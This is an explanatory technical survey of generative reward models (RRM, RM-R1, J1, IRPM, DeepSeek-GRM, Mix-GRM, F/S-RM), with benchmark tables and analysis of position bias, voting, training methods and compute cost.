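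The team assembled about 420,000 preference pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 80,000 | Existing dataset |
| Tülu 3, an open training collection | 80,000 | Existing dataset |
| New responses to Tülu 3 prompts | 80,000 | GPT-4o |
| Questions with known answers | 180,000 | A program that checked the answers |

RRM-32B was trained on examples from the four sources in a ratio of 5:1:1:1, so more than 60% came from Skywork-Reward. RRM-7B was not trained on the last source.

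To measure the value of written reasoning, the team trained DirectJudge from the same base models and on the same data, but to give only a verdict. PandaLM Test, in the last row, measures agreement with human preferences.

| Benchmark | DirectJudge-7B | RRM-7B | DirectJudge-32B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |
| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
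| Chat Hard | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Reasoning | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| PandaLM Test | 70.3 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 78.8 |

Written reasoning helped a lot on math and code but had mixed effects elsewhere. The larger RRM scored four points below DirectJudge on Chat Hard and led it by less than a point overall. The scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (v0.2) beat both on RewardBench.

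RRM's advantage is much clearer on PPE's knowledge, math and science questions. RRM-32B judged 80.7% of these pairs correctly. Each judge also selected one of 32 responses to each question. The selected answer was right 77.4% of the time with RRM-32B and 66.8% with RRM-7B, compared with 56.0% for GPT-4o and 55.8% for the Skywork model.

Training also changed how RRM reasons. The team counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in its judgments and found signs of self-checking in 63% of them, compared with 53% for the 32-billion-parameter base model. Keyword counts don't show that the checks were sound, and R-Align, covered later, examines cases where RRM-32B reaches the right verdict for bad reasons.

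### Ranking more than two responses

RRM can compare only two responses at a time, so the paper uses two methods to handle larger sets. One is a knockout tournament, which pairs the responses at random and advances the winners until one remains. This takes only $n - 1$ comparisons for $n$ responses, but one mistake can eliminate the best response. If only one of 32 responses is correct, it has to win five rounds, and a judge that is right 90% of the time would select it about 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

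The other method is the Elo rating system from chess. Each response plays several others, and its rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, with larger changes for unexpected results. A response with rating $R_i$ should beat one with rating $R_j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. Elo needs more comparisons, but it gives every response a number, whereas a knockout only identifies a winner. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response.

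Elo adds little over a knockout tournament when the goal is just to find the best response. When RRM-32B was used to choose among eight solutions to each MATH problem, the knockout reached 90.0% accuracy and Elo reached 90.3%. Elo's full round robin takes 28 comparisons, four times as many as a knockout. Repeating each knockout comparison eight times and taking the majority raised the knockout's accuracy to 90.4%.

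For policy training, Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and compared each with four others chosen at random, making 32 comparisons. This sampling didn't reduce the number of comparisons, since comparing every pair once takes only 28. Elo ratings from these comparisons served as rewards for a 7-billion-parameter policy, which improved steadily on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two tests of academic knowledge, without seeing any reference answers.

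They also used RRM to label pairs for direct preference optimization. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy rose from 18.3 to 55.4 on ArenaHard with labels from RRM-32B, to 53.8 with RRM-7B and to 51.9 with GPT-4o. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so the ranking of the three labelers is uncertain. Labels from any of the three produced most of the improvement.

### RM-R1 and a different procedure for each kind of prompt

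RRM uses the same general instructions for every prompt. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the judge first classify the prompt as chat or reasoning. For a chat prompt, the judge writes a rubric with weights, justifies the weights and then uses the rubric to evaluate both responses. For a reasoning prompt, where a rubric would help little, it solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the responses.

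The team trained one group of models from ordinary Qwen2.5 Instruct models in two stages:

1. **Distillation.** The model learns to imitate about 8,700 judgments by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, about a quarter of which reached the wrong verdict. OpenAI's o3 then received the correct verdict and rewrote those.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model trains with GRPO on another 64,000 pairs, with seven judgments per pair and the same reward as RRM.

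A second group started from the same kind of reasoning models as RRM and skipped the first stage.

Before training, the team found that one source, which made up about 30% of the Skywork-Reward dataset, had a formatting marker from a chat template in every rejected response and in none of the chosen ones. A reward model could identify the chosen response from the marker alone, so the team removed the whole source. RRM took most of its examples from Skywork-Reward and may have learned this shortcut.

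These are the results for the largest models, with the best earlier scalar model for comparison:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5 Instruct (32B) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1, from a reasoning model (32B) | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

RM-R1's lead came from RM-Bench, where the version built on a reasoning model scored 91.8 in math and 74.1 in code. No earlier model in the comparison had exceeded 74 in math or 64 in code. Within months, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 beat both RM-R1 models on RM-Bench and RMB without generating any text.

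Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit of good rubrics with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Response A lists eleven symptoms, and response B lists seven with explanations. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning wrote a rubric about relevance, coverage and clarity, and picked A for its longer list. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight, 40%, and picked B, the labeled winner. But even with the better rubric, one of its reasons was the mistaken claim that vision loss is not typical of the disease. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss.

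### J1 and position bias

Pairwise judges also have position bias. On JudgeBench, untrained Llama 3.1 8B was right 67% of the time with the responses in one order and 42% with them swapped. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses its training method on this bias.

J1 is a pair of judges from Meta, built on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained them on EvalPlanner's 22,000 constructed pairs of responses, with no new human labels. Each pair appears in both orders within the same training batch. One variant adds a consistency reward, which the judge gets only if it picks the right response in both orders.

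Another variant avoids the problem by scoring each response separately from 0 to 10. The training data doesn't include correct scores, so training rewards the judge for giving the preferred response the higher score. However, this pointwise judge can give both responses the same score.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE's correctness questions. The last column counts verdicts that changed with the order of the responses; for the pointwise judge, it counts ties instead.

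| Judge | First order | Swapped order | Right in both orders | Flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| J1, each pair in one random order | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1 with the consistency reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1, pointwise | – | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Training on both orders of each response pair barely changed the number of verdicts that flipped when the order was swapped, while the consistency reward reduced it by about a fifth. GRPO may limit how much either method can achieve, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of sampled judgments. A judge that always picks the first response is right every time in one order and wrong every time in the other, so the rewards within each group are identical and don't correct the bias. The same happens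 with the consistency reward, which gives all of this judge's judgments zero. Either method can therefore reduce the bias only when it doesn't determine every verdict.

The pointwise judge does not distinguish good responses from bad ones any more accurately than the judge with the consistency reward, although it looks far better in the fourth column. A verdict that flips is right in one of the two orders, so it deserves half credit, and so does a tie. By that count, the judge with the consistency reward scores $43.9 + 14.4 = 58.3$ and the pointwise judge scores $53.8 + 4.7 = 58.5$. The pointwise judge's advantage is that it gives a clear tie instead of a verdict that depends on the order.

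J1 also tested a reward of −1 for wrong verdicts instead of 0. GRPO's normalization cancels this change. In the earlier example with six correct judgments out of eight, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73 under either rule. Yet with the penalty, the judge's score fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval and rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench. If J1 used the standard formula, most of these differences are chance variation between training runs. Gaps of a few points between other versions of these judges could also be chance, especially on small benchmarks.

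### What reinforcement learning adds

All three teams credit their training methods for their results, but their judges also benefited from imitating stronger models or from starting with capable base models. RM-R1's experiments allow some of these effects to be separated. They all start from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct:

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 85.8 |
| Distillation only | 89.0 |
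| Reinforcement learning only | 89.5 |
| The same, with rubrics | 90.1 |
| The same, with rubrics and separate procedures for chat and reasoning | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning with both | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, although Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient. Distillation alone produced 3.2. Each method produced most of the improvement by itself, so the judge probably learns many of the same things from both. Adding distillation to an otherwise complete setup gained 0.6 points, which is within sampling error. Distillation did make training more stable, since the reward of a 14-billion-parameter judge trained without it fell sharply near the end.

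The reasoning is also more valuable than RewardBench scores suggest. A version trained on all the data to output only a verdict scored 90.9 there, almost the same as RM-R1, but it was four points behind on RM-Bench and seven behind on RMB.

J1 provides a cleaner test of the learning method, because it shares its data and base models with EvalPlanner, which used direct preference optimization. Another useful comparison is with Llama models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 on 800,000 general examples, with no training as judges. These are averages of the scores that Whitehouse and colleagues report on six tests:

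| Training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 64.6 |
| Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4 | 67.6 |
| EvalPlanner | 55.9 | 72.3 |
| J1 | 61.5 | 74.1 |

Reinforcement learning beat EvalPlanner by 5.6 points for the small judge but only 1.8 for the large one. Imitating general reasoning helped less than training on judgments, particularly at 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 averages 77.4 on these tests when prompted to judge, so a much stronger base model can matter more than any of these training methods.

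A later version of J1, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, supports this. It scored 90.3 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.7 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama version, but J1's training raised Qwen3's average over four benchmarks by only 2.6 points, so Qwen3 already had most of this ability before the training.

The type of base model matters as well as its strength. At 7 billion parameters, RM-R1 averaged 73.9 when built on Qwen2.5 Instruct and 69.2 when built on a reasoning model. The reasoning version scored 17 points higher on RM-Bench math but 11 points lower on RMB, which covers everyday requests. A developer should therefore choose the base model based on the tasks the policy will be given.

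### IRPM and the cost of comparing pairs

Comparing all pairs of responses becomes compute-intensive in policy training because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. A pointwise judge needs only one evaluation per response, but training one usually requires absolute ratings, which are harder to collect than preferences. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use only preference pairs to train a pointwise judge that writes critiques.

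IRPM evaluates the chosen response $G$ times and the rejected response $G$ times, each time writing a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. It compares every score with the average score of the other response. If $s_i^c$ and $s_j^r$ are scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\bar{s}^c$ and $\bar{s}^r$ are the averages, the rewards are

$$r_i^c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_i^c > \bar{s}^r + \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_j^r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_j^r < \bar{s}^c - \delta \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

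The margin $\delta$ is 0 if annotators called the chosen response "better" and 1 if they called it "much better". GRPO then computes advantages separately for each response's evaluations.

Suppose the judge evaluates each answer about chocolate four times, giving the correct one scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5 and the dangerous one 7, 6, 5 and 3. The averages are 6.5 and 5.25. With a margin of 0, only two evaluations get −1, the one that gave the correct answer a 5 and the one that gave the dangerous answer a 7. With a margin of 1, the thresholds become 6.25 for the correct answer and 5.5 for the dangerous one, so the two 6s also get −1. Training then makes the critiques that led to those scores less likely.

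The team first used the average of $\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r)$ as the reward, which is closer to the Bradley-Terry model, but training collapsed. That reward keeps growing as the scores move apart, even after they are in the right order, so it pushed scores toward the extremes. The rule above stops rewarding a larger gap once a score has passed its threshold.

Song and colleagues trained judges on 21,000 pairs from HelpSteer3. With Qwen3-32B as the base, the pointwise judge IRPM averaged 77.1 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, compared with 71.6 for a Bradley-Terry model and 77.7 for a pairwise judge trained on the same pairs. In a test with Qwen3-8B and equal numbers of training samples, the pairwise judge led by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Pointwise scoring therefore loses a little accuracy, partly because 8.2% of comparisons end in a tie. Averaging eight scores for each response removes nearly all ties.

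Two of the paper's other comparisons exaggerate IRPM's gains. In its JudgeBench results, J1 and EvalPlanner get credit only if their verdict is right in both orders of the responses, while IRPM gets half credit for a tie. The paper also reports a 24.7-point improvement over Llama 3.1 8B, but that model's baseline scores are 39.7 on RM-Bench and 32.8 on PPE's human preferences, well below what guessing would score. The untrained model was probably failing to produce usable scores, so much of the gain may come from fixing that.

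The critiques seem to inform the scores. When GPT-5 was given only the critiques, its predicted scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the judge's actual scores. Training the judge to output scores without critiques lowered the average on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by 2.4 points. Neither result shows that the critiques are accurate, because a score can follow from a critique that is wrong.

With groups of eight responses, IRPM needs 8 evaluations per prompt, compared with RRM's 32 comparisons. The team also measured the time needed to train three reward models on the same base model and hardware, and then to train a policy with each:

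| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Time spent on rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

IRPM takes longer to train than RM-R1 but saves 61 hours on each policy, so its total time is lower after the first policy. The scalar model is still the fastest, taking less than half of IRPM's total time.

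IRPM's compute savings did not make the policy worse in the main experiment. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained with IRPM rose from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a larger gain than with RRM or the scalar Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. RM-R1 did better than IRPM with a single score per response. Averaging four IRPM scores per response raised the result to 56.6%, above RM-R1, but took about as much compute as the pairwise judges. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained with IRPM reached 65.0%, close to the 66.6% that an earlier project achieved by training on reference answers.

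## DeepSeek-GRM and the use of more inference compute

A judge that writes its reasoning can use extra inference compute by evaluating the same responses several times or by reasoning for longer before it decides. DeepSeek designed DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model built on Gemma 2 27B, mainly to benefit from repeated evaluation. Liu and colleagues published it in April 2025, a month before RRM, RM-R1 and J1 appeared.

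### How DeepSeek-GRM judges responses

DeepSeek-GRM writes its whole judgment in one output. It first writes principles, which are weighted criteria for the specific request. It then critiques every response against these principles and finally gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10. DeepSeek-GRM chooses its principles after reading the responses, unlike RubricRM, whose rubric writer is given only the prompt.

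For the question about dogs and chocolate, the principles might be factual accuracy (50%), advice for an owner whose dog has already eaten some (30%) and clarity (20%). The critique would be that response A names the poison and response B calls a small piece harmless. The scores might be 8 for A and 3 for B. The model writes these scores as text and doesn't compute them from the weights, so they may not match the weights.

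DeepSeek-GRM gives each response its own score, so the same format works for one response, a pair or a longer list. On RMB's best-of-N questions, accuracy changed by half a point or less when the model scored a whole list at once instead of in pairs. It can therefore score eight responses in one output, whereas RRM needs seven comparisons just to find the best one.

### The pilot experiment on principles

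Before training the model, the team tested whether principles help existing models. GPT-4o wrote principles for each test question and scored the responses with them, four times per question. The team kept only the principles that had led to the correct choice, then gave them to GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B:

| Judge | Principles | RewardBench, Chat Hard | PPE, instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
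| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own, unfiltered | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Its own, unfiltered | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Unfiltered principles helped Gemma on Chat Hard but otherwise made almost no difference. Filtered principles helped in all four cases. However, the filter used the correct answers to the test questions, so the remaining principles may have contained hints about which response to pick. Even with that advantage, they raised GPT-4o's scores by less than two points.

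Filtering principles requires correct answers, which a judge doesn't have when it is in use, so the team trained DeepSeek-GRM to write good principles from the start. This seems to have worked, since GPT-4o scored 78.1 and 58.3 with the finished model's principles, slightly higher than with the filtered ones.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

The team calls its training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. It has two phases:

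1. In rejective fine-tuning, an older and larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each training example three times. The team discards judgments that fail to give the best response the highest score, and drops examples that the model gets right all three times, because they are too easy. DeepSeek-V2.5 also makes one attempt with the correct answer in its prompt, which yields usable judgments for some of the hardest examples. DeepSeek-GRM then learns to imitate 186,000 of these judgments, mixed with about a million general instruction examples.
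2. In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM writes four judgments for each of 237,000 examples and trains on them with GRPO. A judgment earns 1 if the best response gets a strictly higher score than every other, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as an error. Some examples contain a single response, which the judge must correctly mark as right or wrong.

The judgments DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote after seeing the answer were less useful than those it wrote without it. Knowing the answer sometimes led it to cut its critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing the judgments written with the answer lowered the fine-tuned model's average score across RewardBench, RMB and both parts of PPE by 0.8 points, while removing the others lowered it by 1.4.

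The second phase needed a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of requests, such as ordinary chat, and became biased toward others.

A model trained only on the general instruction data averaged 66.1. Adding the first phase's judgments raised the average to 68.8, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 68.7, and adding both raised it to 69.9. As with RM-R1, each method alone produced most of the gain. A version that wrote critiques without principles reached 67.5, so the principles contributed about as much as either phase alone.

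### Adding up the scores

To use more compute, DeepSeek-GRM samples $k$ judgments, with the responses in a new random order each time, and adds up the scores. If judgment $j$ gives response $i$ a score of $S_{i,j}$, the final score is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

With 32 judgments, the total score can be any whole number from 32 to 320, so it can separate responses that would often tie on a ten-point scale. Each judgment may also use different principles, so the total can reflect more aspects of the responses than any one judgment does.

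Summing the scores accounts for the size of each difference, which a majority vote ignores. Suppose three judgments score two responses (9, 5), (6, 7) and (6, 7). The second response wins the majority vote, but the first has the higher total, 21 to 19. Summing helps if large differences are more often right than small ones. If they aren't, one wrong judgment with a large difference can outweigh two correct judgments.

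In one case from the paper, two responses contain almost the same code for computing a number sequence, and only the second is correct. The first of three judgments wrongly identified an error in both and scored them (8, 8). The other two identified the real error and gave scores of (5, 9) and (7, 10). The summed scores were 20 and 27, so voting picked the correct code even though one critique was wrong.

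### The meta reward model

Summing gives careless and careful judgments equal influence. The team therefore trained a second reward model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgment picks the right response. This scalar model, also built on Gemma 2 27B, takes the request, responses, principles and critique as input. The system then sums the scores from only the half of the judgments that the meta reward model rates highest. In the coding case, the meta reward model gave −15.8 to the judgment that tied the responses, and 1.3 and 1.7 to the two correct ones.

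Suppose DeepSeek-GRM judges the two answers about chocolate four times, with response A's score first:

| Judgment | Score of A | Score of B | What the critique rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | A's accuracy and B's friendly tone equally |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | A's warning about the poison |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | B's warmth |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | B's greater detail |

Both responses total 28, so plain voting produces a tie. If the meta reward model rates the first two judgments highest, the correct response wins 15 to 13.

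The meta reward model also reads the responses themselves, so it could work out which response is better and favor the judgments that agree. The results suggest it partly does. The team's ordinary scalar model, trained on nearly the same data, scored 66.7 on PPE's correctness questions and 57.9 on RMB. Plain voting with 32 judgments was weaker on PPE correctness (60.4) and stronger on RMB (69.7). Keeping only the judgment that the meta model rated highest gave 65.2 on both, which is closer to the scalar model's score on each benchmark than voting was. Some of the gain may therefore come from combining a generative judge with a scalar one rather than from spotting bad reasoning.

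### What more samples gain

The table shows average scores on the same benchmarks. The pairwise judge, which the team trained in the same way as DeepSeek-GRM, writes a critique and names the better response. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next word, so it produces only one judgment.

| Judge | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judge | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
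| CLoud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM, first phase only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the meta reward model | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Using eight samples instead of one raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the pairwise judge and 0.3 for CLoud. Reinforcement learning barely changed DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy with one sample, but it nearly doubled the gain from using eight.

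These gains are smaller when measured against greedy decoding. Voting only helps if the judgments differ, so the team sampled words with some randomness, which lowered DeepSeek-GRM's score on a single judgment by two points. Most of the 2.7-point gain from eight samples only recovered that loss. Compared with one greedy judgment, eight samples gained 0.7 points and 32 samples gained 1.1. Adding the meta reward model to the 32 samples gained another 1.8.

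A scalar reward model gives a response the same score on every run, so voting over several runs doesn't change the ranking. Liu and colleagues found that CLoud's scores hardly varied between runs, even when its critiques changed a lot. Its scoring head may be relying mainly on the response rather than the critique.

The team argues that more samples can replace a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 samples from the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 88.5, while a single judgment from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4. However, the larger version had no reinforcement learning and learned from only 50,000 judgments. The smaller model also mainly saves memory. Its 32 judgments take more than 20 times as much computation as one from the larger version, which activates only about 37 billion parameters for each word it writes.

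Better training data later improved reward models much more than voting did. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 runs only once per response, but it scores 10 to 20 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM with the meta model on RMB and both parts of PPE.

### When voting makes a judge worse

If a judge is right with probability $p$ and its judgments are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

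$$p^3 + 3p^2(1 - p).$$

For $p = 0.7$, this is $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$, so three votes raise the judge's accuracy from 70% to 78%. For $p = 0.4$, it is $0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352$, so three votes lower accuracy from 40% to 35%. More votes move accuracy further in the same direction, toward 100% or 0%.

A judge's average accuracy doesn't determine which of these will happen, because $p$ differs between pairs. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on 60% of pairs and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. Three votes raise the average to 72%, but 31 votes lower it to about 65%. With unlimited votes, it falls to 60%, the share of pairs on which the judge is usually right.

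DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy rose from 67.9% with a single judgment to 71.0% with 32 votes. If every judgment had an independent 67.9% chance of being right, 32 votes would reach about 98%, so the judge must make many of the same mistakes nearly every time.

Voting helped least on questions of fact and logic. Going from one sample to 32 raised scores by 3.3 points on RewardBench and 5.3 on RMB, but by only 0.9 on PPE's correctness questions. On the coding questions in that set, accuracy was 50.1% with a greedy judgment and 49.9% with 32 votes, both about what guessing would give.

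The team also examined ten wrong judgments from each benchmark. The principles were sound in most cases, but the critiques were often wrong because the judge lacked expert knowledge or failed at tasks such as counting and matching patterns. More samples can't supply missing knowledge, but including a reference answer in the prompt raised accuracy on PPE's correctness questions from 59.8% to 91.6%.

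Some of DeepSeek-GRM's apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In one published example of a failure, a user complains that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices are out of date. The first response says it has no live data and explains where to find it. The second lists "updated real-time prices", which it probably made up. DeepSeek-GRM preferred the first response, 7 to 5, but the label favors the second. DeepSeek-GRM's critique is still flawed, because it describes the second response's prices as accurate when the model had no way to check them.

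RRM also gains a little from voting. On RewardBench, 16 votes raised RRM-7B from 82.2 to 84.8 and RRM-32B from 91.2 to 91.9. With five votes per comparison, RRM-32B's accuracy on PPE's knowledge, math and science pairs rose from 80.7% to 81.7%. When it chose among 32 responses in a knockout, the share of correct selections rose more, from 77.4% to 79.7%, according to *Reward Reasoning Model*. Small improvements in each comparison can add up over the knockout's five rounds.

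### Longer reasoning

A judge can also spend extra compute on a single, longer judgment. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, on 300 RewardBench questions. It scored 84.9, slightly less than the 86.0 that the much smaller DeepSeek-GRM got on the full benchmark with one greedy judgment:

| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
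| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 97.1 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM (27B) | 86.0 | 94.1 | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 |

With 300 questions, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the overall difference means little. The differences by category are larger, with DeepSeek-R1 12 points ahead on reasoning and 15 behind on safety, where a judge has to know which requests a model should refuse. DeepSeek-R1 was not trained as a judge, which may explain the safety result better than the length of its reasoning does.

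During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-GRM learned to vary the length of its judgments by type of question. Its judgments lengthened most on reasoning questions, stayed about the same length on chat and became slightly shorter on safety.

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports a clearer benefit from longer thinking. Guo's team limited the number of tokens RRM could use for reasoning. When RRM reached the limit, the system cut off its reasoning and gave it a few more tokens to state its verdict. On RewardBench, a higher limit led to higher accuracy for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Because the limit could only shorten the reasoning, the experiment shows that cutting RRM's reasoning short lowers its accuracy, but not whether RRM would improve if it reasoned for longer than it normally does.

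Research on problem solving suggests that such gains eventually stop. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning length of two models from 500 to 16,000 tokens. They inserted the word "Wait" when a model would have stopped early and cut off its reasoning at the limit. On 60 competition math problems, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 28.2% with 500 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. The final drop is less than one problem, so it is weak evidence that long reasoning hurts, but the gains had clearly ended. On 198 science questions, accuracy peaked at 10,000 tokens and then fell by 2.5 points.

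The best length also depended on difficulty. On MATH, the easiest problems needed about 1,000 tokens and the hardest about 7,500. Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a correct answer had become wrong, and in two thirds of them the model had reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. They didn't test reward models, but a judge could reject a correct verdict in the same way.

### Covering more criteria or solving the problem first

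In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. Their judge, Mix-GRM, uses breadth reasoning, which checks a response against many criteria, and depth reasoning, which first solves the problem and then evaluates the responses using that solution.

The team created training examples by having a language model split ordinary critiques into small units, each with a principle, a judgment on that principle and a verdict. For breadth, the team sampled several critiques of the same pair, merged their units and removed duplicates and rare principles. For depth, the model solved the problem, kept at most three principles and rewrote the judgments using its solution.

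Mix-GRM started from the base version of Qwen3-8B. It first learned to imitate 9,000 critiques, with breadth reasoning for questions of preference and depth reasoning for questions with correct answers. It then trained with GRPO on another 21,000 pairs, using an outcome reward. For comparison, the team trained judges on ordinary critiques, on breadth alone and on depth alone:

| Training critiques | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
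|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Both (Mix-GRM) | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation training, breadth reasoning improved preference judgments and hurt correctness judgments, while depth reasoning did the reverse, but the differences were only one to two points. After reinforcement learning, the depth-only judge caught up on preferences, so breadth reasoning no longer had an advantage there. Breadth reasoning's disadvantage on correctness grew to almost five points compared with ordinary critiques.

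Two examples from the paper illustrate the difference. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan. One response is detailed but in English, and the other is in Japanese. The breadth judge checked the language and picked the Japanese response, while the depth judge concentrated on the history and picked the English one. The second example is a chemistry question about which reaction is most likely to occur. The breadth judge preferred a longer answer that discussed more of the options but chose the wrong reaction. The depth judge worked out the right reaction first and then picked the correct answer.

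Mix-GRM has to choose between the two kinds of reasoning by itself. It used the intended kind for 73% of test questions after imitation and 95% after reinforcement learning, even though the reward did not depend on which kind it used. RM-R1's instructions make a similar distinction explicit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two categories are too few for some tasks. A research report, for example, needs both correct claims and good writing, and a judge that uses only one kind of reasoning may miss problems that the other would catch.

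The improvement didn't come from longer critiques, since Mix-GRM averaged 731 tokens per judgment, compared with 702 for depth alone and 824 for breadth alone. Breadth reasoning also resembles voting, because merging several critiques into one training example teaches the judge to cover in one output what it might otherwise need several outputs to cover. In a separate test, results kept improving as more critiques were merged, up to four. Keeping only the ten most common principles worked better than keeping all of them, much as the meta reward model worked better than a plain sum.

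### The cost of judging and Fast-Slow Thinking RM

Liu and colleagues say that low efficiency is a main limitation of DeepSeek-GRM and hinders its large-scale use in reinforcement learning. Eight judgments written in parallel don't take much longer than one, but they need about eight times as much computation. This computation could instead be used to generate more responses, an objection that also arose from the compute-matched tests of math verifiers. The team suggests writing and storing the principles for each request in advance, which would save part of the work.

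A system can also reserve written reasoning for difficult pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, from March 2026, describes a single model, F/S-RM, that does this. Its first token is a fast verdict, A or B. This takes one pass through the network, about as much computation as a scalar model needs, although F/S-RM compares two responses instead of scoring each one separately. If the fast verdict is uncertain, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason in writing before it decides again.

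The developers built 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions on Qwen3 with 20,000 training examples. They first trained the fast verdict with a form of the Bradley-Terry loss, plus a penalty for assigning probability to any token other than A and B. They then trained the written reasoning with GRPO.

Two measures decide whether the model should reason. The first is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts:

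$$C^I = |P(\text{A}) - P(\text{B})|.$$

The second measure averages $-\log P(w)$ over the $k$ most probable words $w$ other than A and B, so it is low when the model gives more probability to words that aren't verdicts. The model reasons only if both measures fall below their thresholds, which are the average values for training pairs where the fast verdict was correct. For example, if A has a probability of 0.55 and B has 0.40, $C^I$ is only 0.15, so the model would probably reason if the second measure was also low.

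These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version, with the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same Qwen3-8B for comparison:

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F/S-RM, fast only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| F/S-RM, slow only | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| F/S-RM, combined | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
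| Tokens saved by combining | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The combined version was as accurate as one that always reasons and used 22.5% fewer tokens on average. It saved the most tokens on RewardBench, where many pairs are easy, and very few on JudgeBench.

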